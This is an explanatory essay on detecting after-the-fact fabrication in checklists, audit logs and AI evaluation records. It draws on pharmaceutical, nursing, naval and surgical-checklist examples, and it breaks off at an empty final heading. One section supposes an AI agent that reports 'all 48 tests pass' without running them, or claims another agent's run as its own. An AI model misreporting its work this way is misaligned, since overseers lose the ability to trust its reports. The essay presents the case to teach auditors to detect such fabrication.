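# Detecting retrospective fabrication in audit logs and AI evaluation records

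## What records are for, and what an AI evaluation record contains

Retrospective fabrication means creating a record, after the fact, of an act that nobody performed or a result that nobody obtained. A prison officer who slept through his rounds fills in the round sheet at six in the morning. A technician writes down a fridge temperature she never read. In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, an employee of the developer, or an AI system working on the developer's behalf, enters a score for a test that never ran. Fabricated records look like honest ones, so people who depend on records have had to find ways to tell the two apart and to keep records in ways that make fabrication harder.

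Accounting, medicine, nuclear power and clinical research have the longest experience with records of this kind. AI evaluation, which tests what models can do and how they behave, is a younger field, but much depends on its records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. The conventions for documenting these tests are still unsettled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST (open for comment until 31 March 2026), states that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

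### The writer, the party being checked and the reader

A record carries information from people who were present at an event to people who were not. An inspector who visits a plant in June cannot watch a valve test done the previous March, but she can read the sheet where the operator wrote the pressure and signed, and infer that the test took place. Her inference is reliable only to the extent that the operator would have left the line blank if there had been no test.

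The writer is the person or device that makes the entry, which at the valve is the operator. The reader is the inspector, who has to reach a judgement without having been there; a regulator, customer or court can also be the reader. The party being checked, which auditors often call the audited party, is the person or organisation whose work the entry describes. The operator at the valve is both the writer and the party being checked, as is a nurse who gives a medicine and then signs for it. If a card reader on the door records when a prison officer entered a wing, the officer is still the party being checked, but the writer is a device that he may be unable to alter.

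*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes this separation a condition of any audit. Suppose a firm states that a person approves every email its AI system sends outside the firm. Before an auditor can test the statement, the firm has to name the records that would settle it and who writes each one, because a reader's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

Records include checklists, operating logs, audit logs and evaluation reports, which work quite differently. Someone draws up a checklist before the work starts, with a space beside each step, so an omission shows as an empty box. In an operating log, a plant's crew notes readings, alarms and switching operations in the order they occur. Nobody knows beforehand how many entries a shift will produce, so a missing one leaves no gap. An audit log records who did what and when, and ideally on whose authority,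 so that someone can check it later. Software usually writes the entries as a by-product of the action. Evaluators write the evaluation report last, drawing on the other documents to describe what they tested, how, and with what result. It is often the only one of the four that outsiders see.

### The parts of an AI evaluation record

An AI evaluation record is the whole bundle of such documents for one round of tests. The system under test may be a language model that simply answers questions, or it may be an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and decides its own next step. The harness is the software that runs the agent and usually writes its log. (Usage varies. Kirgis and colleagues reserve "scaffold" for the tools and prompts around the model and "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts it, tracks its calls and handles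 grading. Others use "harness" for both.)

| Part | What it holds | Who or what usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | The test questions or assignments, their identifiers, the expected answers | The benchmark's creators, or the developer |
| Model version | The exact model under test and the service that supplied it | The harness, from the staff's instructions |
| Harness | Name and version of the software, revision of its code | The developer or an outside software project |
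| Settings | Prompts, randomness of the output, reasoning effort, limits on time and length | The staff who run the test |
| Transcripts | Step by step, what the model was given, wrote and did | The harness, with the agent's own text inside |
| Scores | A result for each task and the totals | Scoring code, a second model acting as judge, or a person |
| Sign-off checklist | The steps required before release, each with a tick or signature | The staff responsible, or an agent to which they delegate the job |
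| Written report | Purpose, method, results and limits of the test | Usually whoever ran the test, often the developer |

The harness has its own row because it can change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because they came from different harnesses. A model's name alone doesn't reliably identify what was tested either, since a provider can change the model and keep the name. The test software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore stores both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported back.

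Transcripts make up most of an evaluation record. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* is a case study of 6,390 of them, and a single transcript can run to dozens of pages. Kirgis and colleagues divide the material into inputs (instructions, tools, stop conditions), execution (the loop of reasoning, tool calls and error messages) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). They want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision too, because an erratic judge or a brittle matching rule can produce a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear. The inputs can also be hard to reconstruct afterwards, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider may each have supplied part of what the agent saw.

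An agent's account of its work is separate from the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes "I have booked the flight". To find out whether the booking exists, graders have to check the final state of the booking system. A record that contains only the agent's claim doesn't show whether the flight was booked.

A program can write much of this without human help. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), produces a log every time someone runs a test with it. The log's fields, listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* reference, include the name and version of the test, the identifiers of its items, the model, the settings, the software packages, the messages, the events and the scores. The log also records the revision of the code and whether the code had uncommitted changes at the time. It gives the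 number of items planned and the number completed without error, so a reader can tell from an honest log if a run was left unfinished.

Outside guidance asks for roughly the same contents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), advises evaluators to keep the full logs of the tested model and of any model acting as judge. They should also record the provider, the code revision and all settings, and label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without the label, a later reader could mistake a trial run for the final test.

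### Who holds the pen

Most of these parts come from the party being checked. The developer's staff choose the settings, run the harness on machines they control, keep the files and write the report. Zhao points out that an agent usually keeps its own log, and that unless someone sets up a second recorder, there is no outside source to compare the entries with. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* uses a logger that the agent cannot see. The log then comes from the researchers' software, which protects better against a misbehaving agent, but the people who ran the test still hold the file.

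Who holds the file matters because the holder can change it. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the guide to Inspect's logs, explains how to correct a score after a run, for instance when the grading code had a bug. The editing function keeps the old value and records who made the change and why. The guide also describes simply loading a log, changing it and saving it back.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported any results. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the published result lacked at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. Where a developer's report could be compared with an outsider's, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent of those details and the developers none. These figures cover only what was published. A laboratory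 may keep details in its own files that it doesn't publish, but an outside reader can't tell from the published page.

Readers can at least learn who wrote the record. Batzner and colleagues propose a common format with a field for whether the developer or an independent party ran the evaluation, because they hold that the two differ in incentives and trustworthiness. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, along with the test's purpose, method, model settings and limits. It also accepts that evaluators must sometimes withhold material, such as questions about weapons or test items that could leak into a later model's training data. A government agency may therefore receive more of the record than the public does, and be able to check more of it.

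### Four times on one line

Four moments in the history of each entry matter for detection. Suppose an agent attempts a test task on Monday at 14:05. This is the event time, when the recorded act took place. The harness writes the result to its log at 14:06, the entry time. On Wednesday, the sealing time, the laboratory deposits a fingerprint of the finished log with an outside party so that any later change will be visible. A regulator opens the file three weeks later, at the review time.

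Event time comes first and review time normally comes last. A record is contemporaneous if the writer made it at the time of the act or directly after. An entry made later may be an openly marked late entry, a reconstruction, a backdated entry or a fabrication. The delay between entry and sealing also matters, because the sealed version will include any change made before sealing as though it had always been there.

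Inspect's log records part of this timeline. Each test item has start and finish times, and a later edit made through the editing function has its own timestamp. A reader can see, for example, that the model worked on an item on Monday and that a named person changed its score on Thursday.

### Integrity, occurrence and completeness

A record can be reliable in one respect and useless in another. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the record was sealed. If a pharmacy seals its register on Friday with twelve boxes of morphine listed, and the same page lists ten on Monday, the register has lost its integrity.

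Occurrence means that every entry corresponds to an act that happened. The prison officer's sheet has an entry for a round at 03:00, when he was asleep. Nobody has altered the sheet since, so it has integrity, but the 03:00 entry fails on occurrence.

Completeness is the converse requirement, that every act that should have an entry has one. Zhao describes a hypothetical agent whose signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway, which a different team runs, has four from the same account. Either the log is missing an entry or a person used the agent's account to send the fourth email, and the log alone is not enough to tell which.

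Zhao takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness from financial auditing, where the international standard ISA 315 separates them. To test occurrence, an auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for the event it records. To test completeness, she starts from a source outside the books, such as a customer's confirmation, and looks for the entry.

### Hashes and digital signatures

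A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public procedure such as SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same string, and changing a single digit in the file produces a quite different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A reader who noted a log's hash in March can therefore check in June whether the log has changed, without having kept a copy. In Zhao's worked case, the mail gateway computes the hash of each attachment it delivers, and the auditor compares it with the hash in the agent's log to confirm that both entries concern the same document. Software can also link a log's entries into a hash chain by putting in each entry the hash of the one before. A matching hash doesn't show that the entries are true, because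 a log of invented entries can be hashed like any other.

A valid digital signature shows that someone in control of a particular key signed a particular version of a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Her software computes a hash of the file and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the key and that exact file, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. The signature doesn't prove when she signed the file, because she could have typed any date into it. It also doesn't prove that the signer is independent. In Zhao's model, the audited party may sign its own records.

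### A laboratory, 200 tasks and 12 boxes

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants to release a new model on a Friday. Its rules require staff to run 200 test tasks on the model and complete a 12-item checklist before release.

By Thursday afternoon they have run 160 of the 200 tasks, and some boxes on the checklist are still empty. Nobody runs the other 40, but that evening an employee enters scores for them and ticks the empty boxes. The record now holds 200 scores and 12 ticks, and on Friday the laboratory releases the model.

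## Late entry, reconstruction, backdating and fabrication

On the same Thursday evening, a second employee at the laboratory ticks the checklist box for a test of the grading code. She ran the test on Tuesday but forgot to sign for it, so beside the tick she writes "run Tuesday, entered Thursday 18:40". This is a late entry, whereas her colleague fabricated his entries by ticking boxes for steps that nobody carried out. Both filled in boxes after the fact, and a reader who sees only the ticks can't tell the late entry from the fabricated ones.

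### Three questions about an entry

Three questions classify most cases: did the act happen, did the writer make the entry at the time, and is the stated or implied time of writing correct?

| Kind of record | Did the act happen? | Did the writer make the entry at the time? | Is the stated time of writing true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late entry | Yes | No, afterwards | Yes, and the writer marks the entry as late |
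| Reconstruction | Yes | No, afterwards, from memory or other traces | Yes, if the writer marks it as a reconstruction |
| Backdated entry | Yes (if not, it is also a fabrication) | No, afterwards | No, the stated time is too early |
| Retrospective fabrication | No | No, afterwards | Usually not |
| Record completed in advance | Not yet | No, beforehand | Usually not |

Late entries and reconstructions get the same answers but differ in where their content comes from. The employee who signs on Thursday knows what she did on Tuesday. Someone who reconstructs a record has lost the original, or never had one, and has to use sources such as emails, instrument files or memory to work out what it would have contained. An honest reconstruction can therefore contain errors that an honest late entry rarely would, so its reader needs to know what sources the writer used as well as when they wrote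 it.

Backdating falsifies only the time of entry, so the record itself can be true or false. A technician who took a reading at 09:00 and wrote it down at noon, giving 09:00 as the time of entry, has backdated a true record. A prison officer who slept through his 03:00 round and logged it at 06:00 as a 03:00 entry has backdated a fabricated one.

Paper forms often have a single box for the time, which makes backdating harder to judge. If the technician writes "09:00" in that box at noon, the time is correct for the event but wrong for the entry. Readers will normally assume the two times are the same, because staff are supposed to fill in the form on the spot. An unmarked late entry therefore misleads them in much the same way as a backdated one, even though the technician wrote nothing untrue.

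A record can also be completed before the event it describes. A nurse might initial the whole ward's eight o'clock medicines at half past seven, intending to give them. If a patient then refuses his tablet, the chart shows a dose he never took. Even if every patient takes theirs, the chart is correct only because the round went as expected. Auditors do something similar when they write their conclusions before the evidence arrives. A plan or forecast is also written before the event, but it doesn't mislead because its readers know the event hasn't happened yet.

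### Gundecking, pencil whipping and dry-labbing

Some fabricated entries carry the correct time. In the US Navy, "gundecking" a log usually means copying the previous hour's numbers, perhaps with slight changes, without making the rounds, according to Paradies (2018), who heard the word during his own service. A sailor may do this at exactly the hour when he should be reading the gauges, so even a reliable timestamp would not reveal the fabrication. *Nuclear Plant Fined $145,000 for “Gun-Decked Logs”*, Paradies's article, applies the word to a plant where at least 13 operators logged rounds that they had not completed.

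He suggests that the term has "something to do with" the false gun deck that made British warships look more heavily armed than they were. He also mentions midshipmen who had to fix the ship's position from the sun and stars as a training exercise. Some instead estimated it by dead reckoning, from speed, heading and time elapsed, and handed in their homework on the gun deck. The two stories don't fit together very well, and he doesn't choose between them. These midshipmen are still a good example of the offence, because their positions may have been nearly right even though they made up the observations.

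"Pencil whipping" means completing or signing a form without doing the work it covers. "Dry-labbing" means writing up laboratory results without running the experiment. The laboratory employee who ticked the empty boxes on Thursday pencil-whipped the checklist and dry-labbed the 40 missing scores.

### Falsified results, selective reporting and honest error

A record can also mislead when every act it describes took place. Suppose the laboratory had run all 200 tasks and the model had passed 122, a score of 61 per cent. An employee who reports 71 per cent has falsified a real result. The false figure replaced a true one, whereas the 40 invented scores had no true scores to replace.

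The alteration can be small. Drug makers measure impurities with chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and plots a peak for each. Some software lets the analyst move the baseline and recalculate, which can make the peaks look smaller or larger, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). (CGMP is current good manufacturing practice, the US rules for making medicines.) An analyst can have good reasons for recalculating, so FDA requires laboratories to follow a written procedure and keep every result, not just the final one.

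Selective reporting omits real results without adding false entries. If an employee runs the 200 tasks five times and publishes only the best run, each figure comes from a real run. His record satisfies occurrence but fails on completeness because it omits the other four runs. The FDA calls the pharmaceutical version "testing into compliance", in which a firm tests one sample after another until one passes.

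FDA has sent warning letters about a disguised form of this practice. Before an analysis, a laboratory injects a standard solution to check that the instrument is working. Some laboratories used samples of the product in these trial runs, which let them see how a sample performed without counting the result as a test. Under FDA's rules, a firm may set a result aside only for a documented, scientifically sound reason, and the batch record must still contain the rejected result and the investigation that justified rejecting it.

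Honest error differs from all of these in what the writer believed. A technician who reads 4.8 and writes 8.4 has made a false entry for a reading she did take. A nurse who signs the wrong patient's chart has recorded an act that never happened. Neither has fabricated anything, but an inspector can't tell from the page what they believed.

A mistake can be corrected in a way that leaves it visible. Under guidance from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an association of medicines inspectorates, staff should cross out the wrong value with a single line so that it stays readable, initial and date the change, and record the reason where appropriate (PIC/S, 2021). They should not use correction fluid, because it hides the original value, which an inspector would want to compare with the new one. According to FDA, a firm must fully investigate suspected falsification, whatever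 the intent, and determine its cause and its effect on patients and products.

### The ALCOA rules in drug manufacturing

Drug regulators have written down in detail what a trustworthy record looks like. US regulations require firms to document certain manufacturing and laboratory activities "at the time of performance". FDA's guidance, which is not itself binding, summarises the wider requirements in the acronym ALCOA: data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate. PIC/S explains the terms as follows:

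- **Attributable:** a reader can identify the person or computer system that did the task, and when. The same goes for any later change.
- **Legible:** a reader can make out the entry and understand it without ambiguity.
- **Contemporaneous:** staff record actions and decisions as they take place.
- **Original:** the record is the first capture of the information, on paper or in electronic form.
- **Accurate:** the record is a truthful representation of the facts.

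The World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) uses the longer form ALCOA+, which adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, keeps the shorter acronym in its *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) and states that the expectations are the same either way. The European Union is revising the documentation chapter (Chapter 4) of its guide to good manufacturing practice. Regulators had finished reviewing comments on a new draft by April 2026, according to Paris's *European GMP Regulations* (2026).

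A fabricated entry can satisfy several of these rules. The sleeping prison officer's 03:00 entry is attributable, because he signed it. It is legible, and it is the original, since no earlier version exists. It fails only on "contemporaneous" and "accurate", and nobody can see either failure by looking at the sheet. The gundecking sailor's entry also satisfies "contemporaneous", because he wrote it on time.

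Some of the detailed rules aim to remove the opportunity to falsify records. FDA doesn't allow laboratory staff to note data on paper that they will throw away after copying the figures into the notebook. That paper is the contemporaneous record, and once it is gone, nobody can check the notebook against it. For the same reason, FDA wants laboratories to save chromatography data after each step or injection instead of at the end of a set.

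PIC/S tells staff to cross out, date and sign any field they leave blank, so that nobody can fill it in later. It also advises firms to number blank forms and account for them after use, because otherwise someone could copy a blank form and rewrite a page to remove an awkward result.

The same guidance allows some honest lateness and rewriting. An operator working under sterile conditions may put the product at risk if she stops to write. A scribe may then record the work as it happens, and the record has to name them both. The operator countersigns wherever possible, and both MHRA and PIC/S accept that she will do so afterwards. The late signature is acceptable because the scribe made the entry at the time and anyone can see who did what.

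According to MHRA's *Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post on the inspectorate's blog, a firm may similarly rewrite a record damaged beyond use if it keeps the original as evidence, justifies the rewriting and has its quality staff approve it. In both cases the regulators care less about the delay than about whether a later reader can see it.

The post also describes how a badly designed form can lead people to backdate checks they did perform. If the instructions call for an equipment check exactly every 60 minutes, an operator who is busy on the hour may do the check at 10:04 and write 10:00, especially if she fears discipline for missing the time. MHRA's remedy is to allow a window, such as every 60 minutes plus or minus five.

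Some manufacturers also keep a single batch record for two packing areas, so staff in one of them can't fill it in as they work. MHRA suggests splitting the record in two. Neither change stops an operator from skipping the check, but both remove a reason for honest staff to write down something false. An inspector then has fewer innocent explanations to consider when a recorded time turns out to be wrong.

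### The marked late entry in medical notes

Hospital staff often have to look after the patient first and write the notes afterwards. By convention, the nurse or doctor heads a delayed note "late entry", gives the date and time of writing, states when the care took place, and signs. Electronic systems usually record the time of writing automatically and leave the writer to enter the time of the event.

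In clinical research, MHRA wants organisations to control blank forms so that nobody can recreate a record, but accepts that this may not be practical for medical records. Marking late entries matters more where such controls are missing, because readers can see when the event happened and when the note was written, and decide how much weight to give a note written five hours later. A dishonest nurse could still write "late entry" above a visit she never made, so the label can't show that the care took place.

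### A nurse writes up six rounds after an emergency

A nurse has to check her patients every hour and record each pulse. Between 22:00 and 03:00 an emergency leaves her no time to write, and at 04:10 she fills in the entries for all six rounds. Each round has to be considered separately, because she may be making a late entry for one and fabricating another.

Say she made four of the rounds and missed those at 01:00 and 02:00. Her entries for the four are late entries if she marks them as such. If she went round at 23:20 and writes 23:00 to keep the column tidy, she has falsified a detail of a real visit. If she remembers visiting at midnight but not the pulse, the honest entry is "seen, no reading noted". If she jotted the earlier readings on a paper towel, she should keep the towel, because it is the original record.

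The honest entry for 01:00 and 02:00 is "not done", with the reason. If she fills in two pulse values between the midnight and 03:00 readings, she has fabricated them, even if the patients slept soundly and her guesses are close to what she would have measured. Unlike MHRA's five-minute window, a form with room for "not done, emergency in bay 4" might have helped her, provided that her manager didn't punish her for using it.

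### An engineer rebuilds an evaluation table from saved transcripts

An engineer loses the file of scores from a test of an AI agent but still has the transcripts. He reconstructs the table by running the scoring code on them again. Under PIC/S's definition, the transcripts are the original record because they first captured the information, and the lost table was derived from them. If the scoring code is deterministic and has not changed, the new table will match the old one. The engineer should state that he rebuilt the table, when he did so, and which files and code version he used.

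Dating the table is harder if a second model did the scoring. A model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript, so judging an old run again can change its scores. If the run took place in March and the grading in June, the table has two event times, and a single date at the top would mislead the reader about one of them.

He may also find that some transcripts are missing. In the laboratory's case, he could rebuild the scores for the 160 tasks that staff ran, but he would have nothing to work from for the other 40. He can leave those rows empty and mark them as missing. If he fills them with the average of the rest, the table will contain 160 reconstructed scores and 40 fabricated ones, and the overall percentage will be the same either way.

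### A model writes a correct summary of a run it did not make

Someone tells an AI agent to run 48 software tests and report the outcome. The agent doesn't run them, but writes "I ran the test suite and all 48 tests pass". An hour later a colleague runs the tests, and all 48 pass.

The report is still a fabrication, even though the tests do pass, because the agent reported running them and never did. It had no test result to report, just as the midshipman had no sighting of the sun. We can classify the entry without deciding whether a model can intend to deceive, because the classification depends on whether the run took place.

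The answer changes if another agent did run the tests and the model read that agent's log before writing. "The other agent's log shows 48 passes" is then an honest second-hand report, and the model is like a scribe, except that it writes afterwards from a record instead of watching. "I ran the tests" would still be false. It fails on "attributable" because it names the wrong agent, and readers would not know that the summary depends on another agent's log.

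In an intermediate case, another agent ran the tests, and the model guessed the results correctly without reading the log. Comparing the summary with the log would reveal no errors. But if the model presents the summary as its own reading of the log, it has fabricated the reading, although not the run. To classify such an entry, one must first decide whether it records the run or the reading.

### A box ticked in good faith

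The checklist has a box labelled "Results reviewed". A new employee receives the results file, sees that it opens, and signs. She thinks the box means she has the file. The person who drew up the checklist meant that the signer had compared the scores with the transcripts, and the manager who decides on the release reads it that way too.

She hasn't fabricated anything, because she believed what she signed. But her manager is still relying on a comparison that nobody made, so the entry fails the audit requirement of occurrence.

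The wording is largely to blame, and "reviewed" is easy to misread. For critical manufacturing steps, PIC/S asks for an independent person to review or witness the work as it happens, and for other staff to review the paperwork afterwards, so a bare signature beside "reviewed" could refer to either. PIC/S advises that a form should make clear what data to enter, and warns that ambiguous instructions lead to inconsistent or incorrect entries. A statement such as "I compared the scores of the 20 tasks listed below with their transcripts" would be much harder to sign by mistake.

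Her good faith excuses the tick only while she misunderstands what the box means. Once someone explains it, she can cross out her signature, date the correction and give the reason, or she can do the comparison and sign again with the new date. If she leaves the old tick unchanged, she knowingly lets the manager rely on a check that never happened.

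## Why a box ticked afterwards is weak evidence

A manager deciding on Friday's release did not see her staff run the tests. She has a checklist with twelve ticks and wants to know whether the twelve steps took place. How much the ticks help her depends on whether her staff leave a box blank when nobody has carried out the step, and she can't tell that from the form.

### How a tick informs a reader

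A tick is evidence of work only if it is more likely to appear when someone did the work than when nobody did. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the chance of a tick when someone did the work divided by the chance of a tick when nobody did. A tick is strong evidence if the ratio is 20, but if the ratio is 1, ticks are equally likely either way and a reader learns nothing from seeing one.

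The argument also depends on people being more likely to tick a box falsely when they fill in the form later. A technician who ticks each box as she finishes the step remembers the step clearly, so a false tick usually means that she noticed the omission and ticked anyway. If she instead fills in the empty boxes at the end of the shift, some may be for steps she did and forgot to sign, and others for steps that nobody did. She may not remember which is which, and some of the steps may have been a colleague's job. If she has to hand in a full form, she will probably tick them all.

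Filling in blank boxes afterwards makes a tick more likely for work that nobody did. It also makes a tick slightly more likely for work that someone did, because forgotten boxes get ticked too, but that chance was already close to 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio therefore falls towards 1, and a tick becomes weaker evidence that the work was done.

### The numbers for 2,000 boxes

Suppose staff carry out 90 per cent of the checks on a form. They tick the boxes for 98 per cent of the checks they do, forgetting the rest, and for 5 per cent of the checks they miss. Out of 2,000 boxes, 1,800 are for checks that took place, and 1,764 of those are ticked. The other 200 are for missed checks, and 10 of those are ticked.

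Of the 1,774 ticked boxes, 1,764 (99.4 per cent) are for checks that took place. Of the 226 blank boxes, 190 (about 84 per cent) are for checks that nobody did.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step, by multiplying the odds before seeing the tick by the likelihood ratio. The odds that someone did a given check start at 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.05, or 19.6, so a tick raises the odds to about 176 to 1.

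Suppose staff go through the form at the end of the day and tick blank boxes regardless of whether anyone did the checks.

| | Staff tick only as they work | They also fill in half the blanks | They fill in every blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks for checks that took place | 1,764 | 1,782 | 1,800 |
| Ticks for missed checks | 10 | 105 | 200 |
| Blanks | 226 | 113 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio of a tick | 19.6 | 1.9 | 1 |
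| Chance that a ticked check took place | 99.4% | 94.4% | 90% |
| Chance that a blank means a missed check | 84% | 84% | No blanks |

When staff fill in every blank, a tick leaves the reader at the 90 per cent confidence she started with, down from 99.4 per cent in the first case. She has also lost the blanks. In the first case she can send someone back to the 226 blank boxes and find 190 missed checks, leaving only 10 that she doesn't know about. In the last case the 200 missed checks are somewhere among 2,000 identical ticks, and she would have to repeat all 2,000 checks to find them.

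The middle column is closer to what an inspector is likely to see. Each remaining blank is as strong a warning as before, but there are half as many, and more than half of the missed checks are now ticked. An inspector who sees some blanks might conclude that staff are being honest about what they missed.

The example also assumes the reader knows that staff do 90 per cent of their checks, but readers often don't know the rate. If staff do only half, a tick made as they work still raises the probability that a check was done from 50 to about 95 per cent, while a tick on a form that somebody always completes leaves it at 50. An outsider who estimates the rate from past forms will be even further off, because forms with every box ticked suggest a rate of 100 per cent.

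### Ticks compared with video in an operating theatre

Researchers can check these assumptions in surgery, because some hospitals film operations. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a surgical safety checklist that the team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic (sign-in), before the first incision (time-out) and before the patient leaves the theatre (sign-out).

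Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the ticks in the electronic patient record with video and sound from 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items, which the circulating nurse ticked on a computer. The researchers counted an item as completed on the video if someone said it aloud at the right stage. By that standard, teams completed 47 per cent of the items on average, compared with 89 per cent according to the patient records.

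The results for individual items are close to the last column of the table. Team members introduced themselves at time-out in 3 of the 45 operations, but nurses ticked the box for introductions in 43. At least 40 of the 42 operations without introductions therefore had a tick, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.05. Someone confirmed the site of the operation aloud before the anaesthetic in 21 operations, but all 45 records had a tick, so the ratio for that item was exactly 1.

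An auditor who compares only totals can mistake an inaccurate record for an accurate one, as one checklist item shows. Before an anaesthetic, the team should discuss the risk that the patient will inhale stomach contents (aspiration). The video showed this discussion in 30 of the 45 operations and nurses ticked the box in 31, but the two sources agreed in only 26 operations (58 per cent). Nurses ticked the box in 21 of the 30 operations where someone raised the risk (70 per cent) and in 10 of the 15 where nobody did (67 per cent).

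The ticks for this item seem to have depended on how the nurse filled in the form. In 31 operations the nurse recorded most of sign-in as completed and ticked the aspiration box every time. In the other 14 the nurse recorded much less and never ticked the box. Several other items about the anaesthetic followed the same pattern.

The gap between 47 and 89 per cent is not a rate of fabrication, because the researchers also marked items as missing when staff did them silently or at the wrong time. Staff checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but hardly ever said so aloud. Teams discussed the patient's position before the anaesthetic, whereas the checklist put it at time-out, so that item scored 0 on video against 43 ticks. They also counted sponges and instruments in every operation, but often too early to qualify. A nurse who took the tick to mean "we did this" could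 have been right about an item marked as missing, since the researchers required the whole team to be told at a set point.

The sign-outs are harder to explain innocently. The video showed no sign-out in nine operations, yet the records contained one for at least six of those. The study still can't show which boxes nurses ticked afterwards, because the hospital's system did not store when the team went through each item. But it does show that ticks can carry almost no information even in a well-run hospital, where the staff had agreed to the filming and knew the cameras were there.

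Other hospitals had similar trouble using the whole checklist, although these studies provide less evidence about what staff recorded. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90 per cent of operations, but completion varied widely and was below half for sign-out. Colorado hospitals reported the checklist as standard practice, but in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) judged compliance suboptimal after trained observers watched 854 cases in ten of those hospitals.

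### A checklist also has to remind people in time

A checklist provides evidence for people who weren't there, and it also reminds the people present to act while they still can. The surgical checklist puts the sponge count before the patient leaves the operating room so that the surgeon can look for a missing sponge. If a nurse ticks the box an hour later, the tick may be true or false, but it comes too late to prompt that search.

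The laboratory has the same problem. Suppose staff must tick one of the twelve boxes before the run to confirm that they are testing the version of the model they intend to release. An employee who reads it on Monday can catch a mistake in a minute. If she first reads it on Thursday evening, she can only learn that the 160 results may belong to the wrong model, and by then she has a strong reason not to check. The reproducibility checklists that researchers complete when submitting papers to AI conferences have a similar weakness, since the experiments are usually over by then.

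Even when every late tick is true, the team has lost the use of the checklist as a reminder. If they do every check from memory and fill in the list afterwards, the record is accurate, but the list won't help them on the day they forget something. A camera in the operating theatre can make up for a weak record, as it did in Copenhagen, but it doesn't remind the surgeon to ask about allergies.

### Deaths before and after the checklist

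The surgical checklist became popular because of a 2009 study sponsored by the World Health Organization, which reported that after hospitals introduced it, complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent of operations and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. A pooled estimate from three before-and-after studies put the risk of death with the checklist at 0.57 times the risk without it.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, which in July 2010 began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after each one adopted it. The first period covered 109,341 operations over three months, ending three months before adoption, and the second covered 106,370 operations over three months, beginning three months after it.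 After they adjusted for the patients' age, health and type of operation, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but not one as large as the earlier studies reported. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010.

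Urbach and colleagues could not say why the benefit had disappeared. Perhaps the checklist doesn't save many lives. The early studies had no randomised control group, so their results may partly reflect other improvements at the same hospitals, or staff taking more care because they knew researchers were watching. The checklist may work only with team training, which Ontario didn't require. Or staff may often have reported checks they hadn't carried out.

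A reliable record could have helped the researchers decide between these explanations, because they could have compared operations with and without a full checklist. But nearly every hospital reported a checklist for 99 or 100 per cent of its operations, so there was almost no variation to analyse. The figures also didn't measure how well teams used the checklist.

Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital whose records had more blanks, with the checklist fully completed in only 39 per cent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death fell by about three quarters among patients with a full checklist (odds ratio 0.23), did not change significantly with a partial one, and rose by more than half (1.57) where staff hadn't completed it at all. Those figures can't be taken at face value, because staff trying to save a bleeding patient are the least likely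 to finish a form, and the blanks may simply have marked the sickest patients. The blanks did at least give the researchers a visible reason to doubt the figures.

Some evidence differs from Ontario's. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, includes an American study in which trained observers assessed whether the checklist was completed, so the study did not rely on the staff's own ticks. Adverse events fell from 23.6 per cent in past patients to 15.9 per cent with team training alone and 8.2 per cent with both training and the checklist. However, the checklist group had only 73 patients, and the researchers did not assign patients at random. The result is consistent with the idea that a checklist helps when people really use it, but it does not settle the question.

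### Why people fill in the boxes

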